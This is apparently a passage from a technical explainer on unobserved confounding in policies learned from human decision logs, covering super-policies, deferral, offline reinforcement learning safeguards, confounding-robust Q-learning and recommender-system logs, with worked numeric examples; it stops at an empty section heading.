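The best rule that ignores the expert's pick gives everyone the pop album and earns 0.70. A system that follows the pick earns 0.42 × 0.86 + 0.58 × 0.70, or about 0.77. The 0.86 is correct for recommending jazz to people for whom the expert picked jazz, although it was badly wrong as an estimate for "always jazz".

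If the expert's error rate is 30 percent, she picks jazz for 460 listeners, of whom only 280 are fans. The jazz album earns 0.61 among them, less than the 0.70 the pop album would earn. Following her earns 0.66 overall, so the system should override her jazz picks and recommend pop to everyone, even though her picks still give some information about taste.

Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, call a policy that uses the pick in the best possible way a super-policy. If $a'$ is the action the person recommends, the super-policy chooses

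$$\nu^*(x,a')=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x,a'].$$

The best policy that uses both the recorded context and the person's choice performs at least as well as the person, and at least as well as the best policy based on the recorded context alone. Such a policy could copy the person's choice or ignore it, so the best one cannot be worse than either.

The paper gives an example with one recorded feature and one hidden feature, each set by a fair coin flip. The person's action fails to match the hidden feature with probability $\varepsilon$. The last row below comes from the paper's general formulas.

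| ε | Person alone | Best policy without the pick | Super-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At $\varepsilon=0$, the action reveals the hidden feature exactly. The super-policy follows the person in one recorded group and does the opposite in the other, where the person always chooses wrongly. At $\varepsilon=1$, the pick is just as informative, although the person's own results are terrible. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the pick adds nothing. (One sentence in the paper says that the super-policy only ties with the standard policy at $\varepsilon=0$, but its table and formula contradict this.)

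A policy that uses the person's choice as an input can improve on the best policy that ignores it only if that choice changes which action is best in at least some contexts. It can improve on the person only if overriding them helps in some contexts. Wang and colleagues state a stricter condition for improving on both, which requires a single context where the opposite action is better whichever one the person chooses. This stricter condition seems unnecessary. For example, a doctor might give older patients a drug exactly when it would help them but give it to too few younger patients, all of whom would benefit. Following her choices for older patients and treating all younger ones does better than both the doctor and the best policy that ignores her choices, even though neither age group meets the stricter condition.

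### What the log leaves out

Two of the four averages in the album table are missing from the log. The log records how the jazz album did with listeners for whom the expert picked jazz, but not how it would have done with those for whom she picked pop. The value of copying her is the average logged reward, 0.77, which needs no correction for confounding, but the value of overriding her depends on outcomes nobody observed.

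At the 30 percent error rate, the log shows an average of 0.61 for jazz and 0.70 for pop, but these averages come from different listeners. Replacing the jazz picks with pop is better only because both groups like the pop album equally. If the listeners with jazz picks would have given pop only 0.50, the log would look the same, but the replacement would lower their average from 0.61 to 0.50.

A trial can supply the missing averages even if it did not record what the expert would have picked. Recommending jazz to a random sample would show that it earns 0.40 across all listeners. The 42 percent with a jazz pick contribute 0.36 of this. The other 58 percent must contribute 0.04, which makes their average 0.04/0.58, or 0.07. In general, with two actions,

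$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x,\,a'\ne a]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]-\mu(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]}{1-\mu(a\mid x)} .$$

The calculation works only if the trial and the log cover the same population and the expert chose freely in the log. With three albums, it gives an album's average outcome only for the combined group of listeners for whom the expert picked either of the other two. A trial that records the expert's pick before randomising gives a separate average for each pick.

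Without a trial, the analyst needs the additional variables from the previous section. Wang and his co-authors use proxies, while Stensrud and Sarvet earlier used an instrument for a single choice between two actions. The assumptions behind those methods are no weaker here. A super-policy's advantage applies to the best possible policy, and a policy learned from confounded data under a false assumption could do worse than the expert.

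### Following the doctor, then taking over

For a sequence of decisions, a super-policy needs a new recommendation from the person at every step, even after it has overruled them. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) doubt that people will keep giving useful recommendations. A doctor who cannot enforce her choice has little reason to think about it carefully, and her answers may become less reliable if she is repeatedly overruled.

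Their alternative, an initiation regime, follows the doctor's decisions up to some point and then lets an algorithm take over permanently. At each step, the doctor states her choice, and the regime compares the expected result of carrying it out, with the option of taking over later, against the expected result of departing from it now. The time of takeover can differ between patients. After taking over, the algorithm uses new measurements and the doctor's choices up to that point, but needs no further input from her.

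Initiation regimes include never taking over from the doctors and taking over at once, so the best one is at least as good as either the doctors or an algorithm that uses only recorded measurements. This holds even if the algorithm comes from a large and perfectly run trial, because doctors may notice things that the trial did not record. Because the regime ignores the doctors' recommendations after the takeover, it can miss information they acquire later.

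Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate the idea with chronic back pain. The BEST trial randomised 630 patients to either the drug duloxetine or enhanced self-care, and three months later to either exercise and manual therapy or a form of psychological therapy. An initiation regime could follow the physician's first choice, then select the later treatment using her second recommendation and the patient's progress. Because the trial did not record what physicians would have recommended, Laurendeau and colleagues combine it with a hypothetical set of 1,000 patients from the same population whose physicians chose freely. The case study therefore demonstrates the method but does not test whether it would reduce patients' pain.

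### Deciding who should decide

A deferral system uses the file to send each case to either a person or an algorithm. It chooses before the person has looked at the case, so it cannot use what they would notice, but it saves them the time of reviewing the cases it sends to the algorithm.

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give an example of how confounding can mislead such a system. All patients have the same file, but half belong to a hidden type. With signs reversed so that higher is better, treatment is worth 2 to the hidden type and 0 to the others, while no treatment is worth 0 to the hidden type and 1 to the others. The human treats 80 percent of the hidden type and 20 percent of the others.

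The human earns 1.2 on average, and treating everyone would earn 1.0. But 80 percent of the treated patients in the log belong to the hidden type, so treating everyone appears to earn 1.6. A system that relied on this estimate would take the decision away from the human and lose 0.2 per patient. Gao and Yin instead compare the human's logged average with the lowest value the algorithm's policy could have under the marginal sensitivity model. With $\Gamma=4$, which matches the human's behaviour in the example, this value is 1.0, below the human's 1.2, so the system leaves the decision to the human.

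Only the algorithm's value has a range in this comparison, so more cases go to people when $\Gamma$ is larger. The same happens when the cost of their time is estimated to be low. This is reasonable if hidden information makes people better decision makers, but it can also leave cases with people who use such information badly, when the algorithm could have done better.

People differ a good deal in how well they decide. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better. Gao and Yin offer a version that sends each case to a particular person and allows a different $\Gamma$ for each person. It requires enough records from every person to estimate how well they decide,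 and an account of how the organisation assigned its past cases.

### The person has to keep choosing

A policy that uses a human's choice as an input still needs a human to make that choice after deployment. If a hospital replaces its doctors with a super-policy, it loses the input that made the policy better than an ordinary one. Even the combination that contraction evaluates needs the lenient judge to decide first.

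The person must also keep choosing in the same way. With a 10 percent error rate, following the music expert earns 0.77. If she becomes less careful because she expects the system to catch her mistakes, and her error rate rises to 30 percent, the same policy earns 0.66, less than the 0.70 available without her. The policy breaks even at an error rate of about 22 percent. The service could not detect this change from the old log.

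Albright (2024) found evidence that advice changes human decisions by comparing bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from blame if a released defendant was later rearrested, so it changed their incentives as well as their information. Choices that judges make after seeing such advice therefore carry different information from choices logged before the advice was introduced.

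Recording a person's choice before showing them the system's recommendation prevents that recommendation from influencing the choice, but people still learn over time how the system behaves. An organisation could also leave a random share of cases entirely to people and keep comparing their results with the original log. A decline would suggest that their judgement, or the mix of cases, had changed.

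## Do the safeguards of offline reinforcement learning protect against confounding?

A system that must decide without first seeing a person's choice can learn only from the log. Offline reinforcement learning has standard safeguards for this, but researchers designed them to address a problem other than confounding. That problem arises even if the logged decisions were random.

### Why rare actions look good

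Many offline algorithms build on Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by regression on the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Taking the maximum tends to select the value the learner has overestimated most. Suppose that in some state ten of the 25 sepsis dose combinations have only four records each, and that 60 percent of patients survive under every one of them. Each combination has a 13 percent chance of showing four survivors out of four, so there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the ten will show no deaths. The learner selects that combination and uses its inflated value in the target for the previous decision.

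A neural network also assigns values to actions that nobody took by extrapolating from the actions people did take, and it can overrate some of them. A learner that could act would try an overrated action, see a disappointing result and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets that correction because it learns only from logged data.

### Staying close to the log

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Scott Fujimoto and co-authors published in 2019, restricts which actions a policy can choose. The version for a finite list of actions models how often each action occurs in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimated value among those that are, say, at least 30 percent as likely as the most common one.

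Conservative Q-learning (CQL), published by Aviral Kumar and co-authors in 2020, leaves every action available but lowers the values of those with little support. Its usual objective is

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,r,s'}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where the averages run over the log and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm pushes down high values, the next term pushes up the values of logged actions, and the last is the ordinary regression error. For a single decision the solution is

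$$Q(a)=\hat r(a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{p(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\Big),\qquad p(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(b)}},$$

with $\hat r(a)$ the average logged reward. Suppose one action makes up 99 percent of the log and earns 0.70, and the other makes up 1 percent and appears to earn 1.00. With $\alpha=0.1$, CQL values the common action at 0.72 and the rare one at about −0.76.

Both algorithms now serve mainly as baselines. Later methods often use simpler ways to keep the learned policy close to the logged decisions. TD3+BC (2021) adds an imitation term to an ordinary algorithm, and implicit Q-learning (2021) avoids evaluating unlogged actions during training. Offline data also often supplement online learning. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) lists work that uses old records to give an online learner a head start or to add to its stored experience, and notes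 that this work, too, assumes no unobserved confounders.

### A common action with the wrong value

In the two-audience example, the harmful policy is to recommend the jazz album to everyone. Jazz appears in 42 percent of the log, 72 percent as often as pop, so BCQ keeps it as an option. With $\alpha=0.1$, CQL lowers the estimated value of jazz from 0.86 to 0.83 and raises that of pop from 0.70 to 0.72. It still recommends jazz, whose true value is 0.40.

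A much stronger penalty, with $\alpha$ above about 0.48, would make CQL rank pop first, but only because pop is more common in the log. Suppose instead that 60 percent of listeners were jazz fans and the expert still chose correctly 90 percent of the time. Jazz would then make up 58 percent of the log and appear to earn 0.93. If every listener received the same genre, jazz would actually earn 0.60 and pop would still earn 0.70. The penalty would now favour jazz, the worse choice, and strengthening it would make the mistake harder to undo.

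Penalties based on statistical uncertainty fail for another reason. They disappear as the log grows, but the error of 0.46 in the value of jazz remains. The $\alpha$ that CQL needs to offset sampling error also shrinks as the log grows.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes confounding as orthogonal to the coverage problem that CQL addresses. The two problems can still occur together, and a learner that handles one may fail because of the other.

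### Copying someone who saw more

Imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the logged action from the recorded state and then take that action. It doesn't use rewards to estimate the value of actions, so confounding cannot inflate those estimates. But the policy lacks the unrecorded information that made the original choices good.

The music expert earns 0.77 per listener. A learner that copies how often she recommends each genre, without knowing anyone's taste, recommends jazz to a random 42 percent of listeners. It earns 0.42 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.70, or about 0.57, which is less than the 0.70 it would earn by always recommending pop. The learner reproduces her frequencies accurately, but its choices don't depend on the listeners' tastes as hers did.

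Giving the learner a memory can create a further problem. Suppose the expert recommends two albums in turn to each listener. In the log, a jazz pick is followed by another jazz pick 79 percent of the time, because both reflect the listener's taste. A learner with access to past picks would learn to repeat them. After deployment, its own first pick is close to random and reveals nothing about taste, so it is a poor basis for the second. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) warn in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* that a long history can help recover hidden information but also widens the gap between the situations in the log and those the learned policy encounters.

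### Disagreement among possible worlds

Pace and colleagues call the different models that fit the same log compatible worlds, and they measure how much these worlds disagree about a policy's value. If $w$ denotes a world, the total variance of an estimated value splits into

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid w)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w]\big).$$

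The first term covers uncertainty from random outcomes and from the limited number of records. The second, called delphic uncertainty, remains even with infinite data.

To estimate the uncertainty that hidden confounding causes, one method trains several models with different architectures and different prior assumptions about the hidden variable. In each model, one network reads a whole patient record and infers a distribution over a hidden trait that stays fixed throughout the record. Other networks predict the logged actions and their value from the recorded state and that trait. Importance weights are used to estimate the value of a new policy under each model. The learner subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of these estimates across models from the training target in conservative Q-learning (CQL), which already handles actions that are rare in the logged data.

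The two music services produce the same album log, but the true value of jazz is 0.40 in the first and 0.86 in the second. Pop is worth 0.70 in both. The variance is about 0.052 for jazz and zero for pop, so the penalty makes pop the better choice once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3. The log does not determine $\lambda$ or guarantee that any of the trained models will resemble the first service. If they all resembled the second, the penalty would be zero. The method therefore does not need an explicit $\Gamma$, but its priors and architectures serve much of the same purpose.

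Pace and colleagues first tested delphic uncertainty on a sepsis simulator with the patient's diabetes hidden. The uncertainty rose with the strength of confounding, and more data did not remove it. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose simulated effect depended on diabetes. Policies trained using this measure also outperformed CQL, BCQ and behaviour cloning, especially when confounding was strong.

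They then used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, with a reward for avoiding circulatory failure. They created confounders they could check by removing recorded variables such as age and diagnosis from the training data. They put these variables back when scoring the policies with a doubly robust estimator. In the table, $\Gamma$ is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same action under two values of the hidden variables, not a ratio of odds.

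| Hidden variables | Γ | BCQ | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Delphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 62.6 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 58.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

When confounding is weak, CQL performs as well as the delphic method or slightly better. With all 14 variables hidden, CQL loses 8.9 points and the delphic method loses 5.4. Confounding accounts for only part of these losses, because a policy without access to a patient's age or diagnosis would do worse even if its estimates were right.

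The scores are off-policy estimates from ordinary hospital records. Pace and colleagues describe them as independent of confounding because the estimator is given the variables they had hidden, but this applies only to the confounders they created. They acknowledge that doctors also acted on information missing from the original data, such as medical history. Six clinicians also compared actions from the learned policies without knowing which algorithm had chosen them. Their ratings favoured the delphic method, which suggests that its recommendations were clinically plausible, but no patient received them.

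### Assuming the worst about actions not taken

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim build the possibility of confounding into the deep Q-network (DQN), a well-known algorithm that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. Their version, Causal-DQN, applies Manski's limits at every step, with no $\Gamma$ to choose:

$$\begin{aligned}\underline Q(s,a)={}&\mu(a\mid s)\Big(\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a')\mid s,a\big]\Big)\\&+\big(1-\mu(a\mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min}+\gamma\min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a')\Big).\end{aligned}$$

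Here $\tilde r$ is the average logged reward and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. The first line covers the cases in which the demonstrator took the action. The second line covers all other cases and assumes that the action would have produced the lowest reward and led to the worst next state.

In practice, each record updates the estimated value of every action. The logged action gets the usual Q-learning target, and each of the others gets the lowest reward plus the discounted value of the worst state in a random sample.

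For the album log, the lower bounds are 0.42 × 0.86 = 0.36 for jazz and 0.58 × 0.70 = 0.41 for pop, so the algorithm picks pop. In the version with 60 percent jazz fans, they are 0.54 and 0.29, and it picks jazz, which is the worse album. Both bounds are valid, but a guaranteed minimum need not identify the better action. Like CQL, this rule favours whatever the logger did often. (The same tendency favours popular items in a recommender.)

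Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator was a trained program that saw the full screen, while the learner saw a partly masked version. In Pong, for example, they hid the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look more effective to the learner than they are.

The comparisons were three DQNs. One played the masked game itself, and the other two learned from the demonstrator, one of them with a memory. Each learner trained for one million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs.

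| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN playing for itself | DQN on demonstrations | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Gopher | gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Boxing | right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | score, lives | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| Average of 12 games (demonstrator = 1) | | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

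Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. The differences from the other learners are very large, but they are weak evidence that confounding held the others back. BCQ and CQL were designed to fix the problems of an ordinary DQN trained on someone else's play, and the experiment includes neither. It also lacks a comparison with behaviour cloning, which matters because an algorithm that assigns the worst outcome to every action the demonstrator did not take will often copy the demonstrator.

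In Breakout, Li and colleagues hid only the score and the remaining lives, which they say should not be major influences on a policy. If so, hiding them can cause little confounding, yet the ordinary DQN still failed completely. Poor support for most actions is a more likely cause than confounding. The same doubt applies to the five other games in which they hid only the score and lives.

The setting is also not fully offline, because the learner receives new moves from the demonstrator throughout training. In the detailed pseudocode, random moves sometimes replace the demonstrator's. The DQN that chose its own moves mainly needed more training time, since its scores usually began to rise after three million steps.

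With a second, generally stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN averaged 55% of the demonstrator's performance. It failed at Boxing because this demonstrator fought in the half of the ring that the learner could not see. When Li and colleagues masked the other half instead, the learner reached the maximum score of 100.

### Using old data only as a guide

Another approach uses the confounded log to guide a learner that will go on to try actions for itself. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, do this with potential-based reward shaping. A potential, $\phi(s)$, scores how promising each state is, and the learner receives

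$$r'=r+\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

instead of the original reward. The added terms cancel along an episode, apart from the potential of the starting state and the final one, which is set to zero. The best policy therefore stays the same however wrong the potential is. A bad potential can waste the learner's time, but with enough exploration it does not change which policy is best.

The potential is an upper bound on the value of each state. The best-case counterpart of the equation above gives this bound by assuming the highest reward and the best next state whenever the demonstrator took a different action. An upper bound suits a learner that can experiment, because visiting an overrated state corrects the estimate, but the learner may never visit an underrated one. With several logs, the potential is the lowest of the upper bounds for each state.

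A robot learning to walk illustrates this. At each step, a hidden condition determines whether an unstable robot needs a short or a long stride. For a robot that cannot sense the condition, a stable posture is worth 5.5 and an unstable one 5.0. In records from a demonstrator that senses the condition and responds correctly, both postures appear to be worth 10. Records from a demonstrator that always responds wrongly give −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so a robot that learned from them would avoid stability. Combining the two sets of records gives upper bounds of 9.5 for stable and 9.0 for unstable. Both bounds are far too high, but the difference between them is correct, and the learner is guided by that difference.

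The online learner adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Li and colleagues bound its regret, which is how much less total reward it earns while learning than the best policy would. For state-action pairs that are clearly inferior according to the potential, the bound grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth.

The experiments used four small grid worlds where wind, which only the demonstrators could sense, pushed the agent off course. In two of them, one demonstrator took a short route past lava but moved only when the air was still. Ordinary values learned from its records drew the new learner towards the same route, where the wind blew it into the lava. With the upper bounds, it learned the safe route faster. In an empty grid, the bounds did no better than the ordinary values. The learner without shaping is a weak baseline, because its standard form assumes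 rewards between 0 and 1 and these tasks included penalties.

### From grids to simulated robots

Juliani and colleagues extended this approach to robots whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. The probability of any exact force is zero, so they use a probability density instead. They also average over logged actions instead of maximising, and search for the best next state only among nearby states. These changes make the calculation feasible, but the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

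The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also may not hold in the experiments. With discounted rewards, it requires the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the learner, but the published settings list 1 for the shaping term and 0.99 for the learner.

The experiments used 18 tasks, created by removing measurements from simulated walking robots and a robotic hand. The baseline, soft actor-critic (SAC), learned online without old data. Two other learners used potentials, one from conservative Q-learning and the other from T-REX, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The fourth was SAC with a memory. Scores are relative to the baseline.

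| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without old data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaping with CQL | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shaping with T-REX | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SAC with memory | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Shaping with causal bounds | 1.29 | 1.09 |

For a hopping robot that could not sense its thigh angle, causal shaping raised the return from 1,450 to 2,762, while CQL shaping lowered it to 1,096. However, much of the average gain comes from one other task, in which the return rose from 372 to 1,442. Without that task, the mean is about 1.14. Results varied widely across the five runs per task.

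The learner with memory used no old data, so it had no confounding to overcome, although Juliani and colleagues credit it with overcoming confounding in some simpler tasks. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish confounding, where something hidden also influenced the recorded actions, from the lack of information an agent has when it cannot see the full state. Memory can supply missing information, for example by letting the agent work out a speed from successive positions. When the simulated cheetah could not sense the angle of its front tip, memory raised the return from 2,013 to 7,957, while causal shaping reached only 2,055. In that task, the missing measurement was a much bigger obstacle than misleading records.

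### Masked screens and human reasons

Hiding part of a simulator's state reproduces the basic mechanism of confounding. In the hopping robot's records, Juliani and colleagues checked that each removed measurement was related to both the action and the next state, given everything else. Researchers can also run the learned policy in the simulator and measure its true performance, which is rarely possible in a hospital. The set-up is close to the real problem when a robot learns from a better-equipped one.

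It is further from human decision making because the demonstrators are mostly trained programs that respond consistently to the hidden variable. Doctors differ in what they notice, and they sometimes misread it. People contributed records for the two robotic-hand tasks, but those records made up less than 1 percent of the data.

The researchers also chose many of the masks so that a good policy remained possible without the hidden information. In Pong, for example, a player can win by returning every ball. In medicine, an equally good treatment rule may not exist for a policy that replaces a doctor but cannot see the patient.

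The masks do not match the theory behind the algorithms very well. The worst-case equations assume that the confounder is drawn anew at each step, but the masked positions of an opponent's paddle or a robot's thigh change little between steps. Juliani and colleagues acknowledge that masking is only one kind of confounding and propose tests with noisy sensors and motors.

The intensive-care experiment comes closer, because real doctors made the decisions and probably took age and diagnosis into account. But its hidden variables had still been recorded. A variable that hospitals routinely record is likely to be related to many others in the file, so a model can infer it more easily than it could infer a doctor's impression at the bedside.

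## Who decides what is shown in a recommender's logs?

Unobserved confounding can be a problem for recommenders as well as for hospitals and courts. Software makes most of the recommendations on a streaming service, and the company could in principle record everything the software used. In practice, the log combines choices made by several programs, staff and users, and no single file records the reasons for all of them.

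### How a film reaches the screen

Suppose a video app shows a user a documentary at the top of the home page. A retrieval model has cut a catalogue of millions of titles down to a few hundred candidates, and a ranking model has ordered them. The documentary may be at the top because the ranking model put it first, because a business rule removed a higher-ranked film whose licence was about to expire, or because an editor reserved the slot. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for separating retrieval from ranking: ranking models are often too slow to score a whole catalogue, and they learn only from items that were already relevant, so they may misjudge the rest.

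Users also search for titles, subscribe to channels and follow links from friends. A log of what people watched mixes these choices with the platform's own. Analysts can avoid part of the problem by treating what the platform displayed as the action and what the user did next as the outcome. For music, Matveev and colleagues count only recommended tracks as actions and treat searches as part of the listener's history.

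Editors resemble the doctors in the earlier examples. An editor might feature the documentary because newspapers are discussing its subject that week. The news coverage would have led more people to watch it anyway, so an estimate of the slot's effect from the log would be too high. If every visitor saw the documentary there, the log also lacks overlap, because it contains no visits from that week without the documentary in the slot.

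### Why the company does not know its own propensities

The documentary's propensity depends on every stage. If the retrieval model includes it in 20 percent of visits by similar users, and the ranking model puts it first in 10 percent of those, its propensity is 2 percent. An analyst who had only the ranking model's 10 percent would give the record a weight of 10 instead of 50 when evaluating "always show the documentary". The ranking model's probability also changes with the other candidates, so an exact calculation must average over every list that retrieval might have produced.

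Companies rarely try to calculate the probability that their recommender shows an item. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, explain that this takes a lot of computation for a large catalogue, and that many systems sample an item without calculating its probability. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, faced another obstacle at YouTube, where several programs made the recommendations and the researchers did not control many of them. Some programs were also deterministic, so their propensities were all 0 or 1.

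### A feature that one model uses and another ignores

Even if the log contains every reason for a recommendation, the team training the next model may leave some of them out. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) at the advertising company Criteo describe several ways this happens.

The two-album example shows the mechanism if software replaces the expert. On Monday, the software uses each listener's taste as a feature. It recommends the better album 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random, so 90 percent of listeners get the better album and the software earns 0.77. The team then drops the taste feature because it is costly to maintain, and trains a new model on Monday's log.

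As in the original example, jazz appears to earn 0.86 and pop 0.70, so on Tuesday the software recommends jazz to everyone, except in its random picks, and earns only 0.43. Tuesday's recommendations no longer depend on taste, so a model trained on them correctly estimates that jazz earns 0.40. On Wednesday, the software switches to pop and earns 0.67. In a simulation with ten possible actions, Merkov and colleagues found the same one-day fall and recovery.

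An A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of a system, can make the problem last. Suppose group A's model ignores taste, group B's model uses it, and both retrain every day on the combined log. Group B's model recommends jazz to users who like it, which raises jazz's success rate in the log. After a day of mostly recommending pop, group A's model retrains on a log in which jazz succeeded in 400 of 520 cases, or 77 percent, and switches to jazz. In the next day's log, jazz succeeded in 720 of 1,320 cases, or 55 percent, so the model switches back. Group A therefore averages a success rate of 0.55, although a model trained only on group A's records would average 0.67. The test shows a gain of about 0.22 from using taste, when the real gain is about 0.10.

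The loss that Merkov and colleagues simulated also lasted as long as the test. Training each model on its own group's records prevents the loss but leaves each model with less data.

Dividing the work between teams can have a similar effect. One team might predict whether a user clicks an advertisement, and another whether the click leads to a sale. Sales are rarer, so the second team may use fewer features to keep its estimates stable. Both models influence which advertisement appears, so each learns from records that depend partly on features it does not have. Merkov and colleagues recommend fitting one model with all the features, then using it to find the best policy that the separate systems can carry out.

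They support the word "pervasive" with simulations and examples of common practice, but do not measure the loss on a live platform. They also argue that recommender systems have access to everything that led to past recommendations, so teams can avoid confounding by including it. This argument holds for a feature a team dropped, but not for an editor's unrecorded reasons.

### Ratings that people chose to give

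Ratings are harder to correct because users decide what to watch and rate. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues consider an audience of horror fans and romance fans. Each group gives five stars to its favourite genre and one star to the other, and mostly rates the films it likes.

Suppose 100 horror fans would each give a horror film five stars and 100 romance fans would each give it one star, so the average across the whole audience would be 3. If each person rates a film with probability 0.5 when they like it and 0.05 when they do not, the film gets 50 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings, an average of 4.6. Inverse propensity scoring recovers the average of 3 by giving each horror fan's rating a weight of 2 and each romance fan's rating a weight of 20, so both groups count as 100 people.

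Schnabel and colleagues used the same weights to measure how accurately a model predicts ratings. To test this, they filled in every missing rating in a public film dataset, then revealed about 5 percent of the ratings, with high ratings more likely to be revealed. They compared two sets of predictions that were correct except for some deliberate mistakes. The table shows the average error in stars.

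| Deliberate mistake | True error | Unweighted estimate | IPS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicting five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimate ranks the model that recommends terrible films as better, because people seldom rate films they dislike. IPS estimates both models' errors correctly, but the researchers knew the propensities, which depended on the ratings themselves. On a real platform, an analyst would need to know how much someone would have liked a film to know how likely that person was to rate it. If the analyst knows only that 55 of 200 people rated the horror film, every rating gets the same weight and the average stays at 4.6.

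The weights can also improve a model's training. Matrix factorisation describes each user and film with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Schnabel and colleagues divide each training error by its propensity, so the rare low ratings count more. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) lists later versions that reduce the variance of the weights or add a doubly robust correction.

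### When the old recommender writes the test

Researchers often evaluate a recommender by hiding part of an old log and checking whether the model predicts the hidden choices. The results depend on what the old system promoted. Suppose a music service has 100 songs and promotes five of them, which account for 800 of the 1,000 listens in the test. Model A predicts 50 percent of the listens to promoted songs and 10 percent of the other listens. Model B predicts 40 percent and 30 percent. Across all 1,000 listens, A scores 42 percent and B 38 percent. If every song counted equally, A would score 12 percent and B about 31 percent.

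In 2021, Amir Jadidinejad, Craig Macdonald and Iadh Ounis described this problem as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses once the analyst accounts for another variable. In Jeunen and London's summary of their argument, the confounder is the unknown recommendation policy behind the test data. The proposed remedy is to weight the records by estimated propensities. But these propensities don't vary by user, so they correct for a song's overall popularity but not for a service's tendency to recommend jazz mainly to jazz fans.

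### Can a viewing history reveal the hidden cause?

A user's other choices may reveal the taste that nobody recorded. A preference for horror, for example, influences many choices, so it leaves a pattern that a factor model can find. Yixin Wang, Dawen Liang, Laurent Charlin and David Blei used this idea in 2018 for the deconfounded recommender. It first fits a factor model to the record of who watched what, giving each user a few numbers that account for why certain films tend to attract the same people. The rating model then uses these numbers as a substitute for the missing taste.

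Alexander D'Amour showed in 2019 that observing many choices does not, in general, identify the effect of a hidden cause. In a simple counterexample, an outcome depends linearly on many choices and one hidden trait. For each choice, an analyst can learn from the log only the sum of the choice's own effect and a contribution from its association with the trait. Many ways of dividing that sum fit the log equally well.

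Wang and Blei deal with this by assuming, among other things, that the choices determine the substitute variable exactly. This can cause a problem with overlap. If people count as horror fans only when they have watched at least five horror films, the log contains no horror fans who watched none, so we can't learn from it how such people would respond.

Some reasons affect only one choice. A friend who knows the user well may recommend a single film that the user is sure to love. That raises both the chance that the user watches it and the rating she gives it, but leaves no pattern in the rest of her history. The deconfounded recommender relies on the assumption that no such reasons exist. It may still predict logged ratings better than an ordinary model, but that would not establish that it has found the confounder.

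### YouTube's correction

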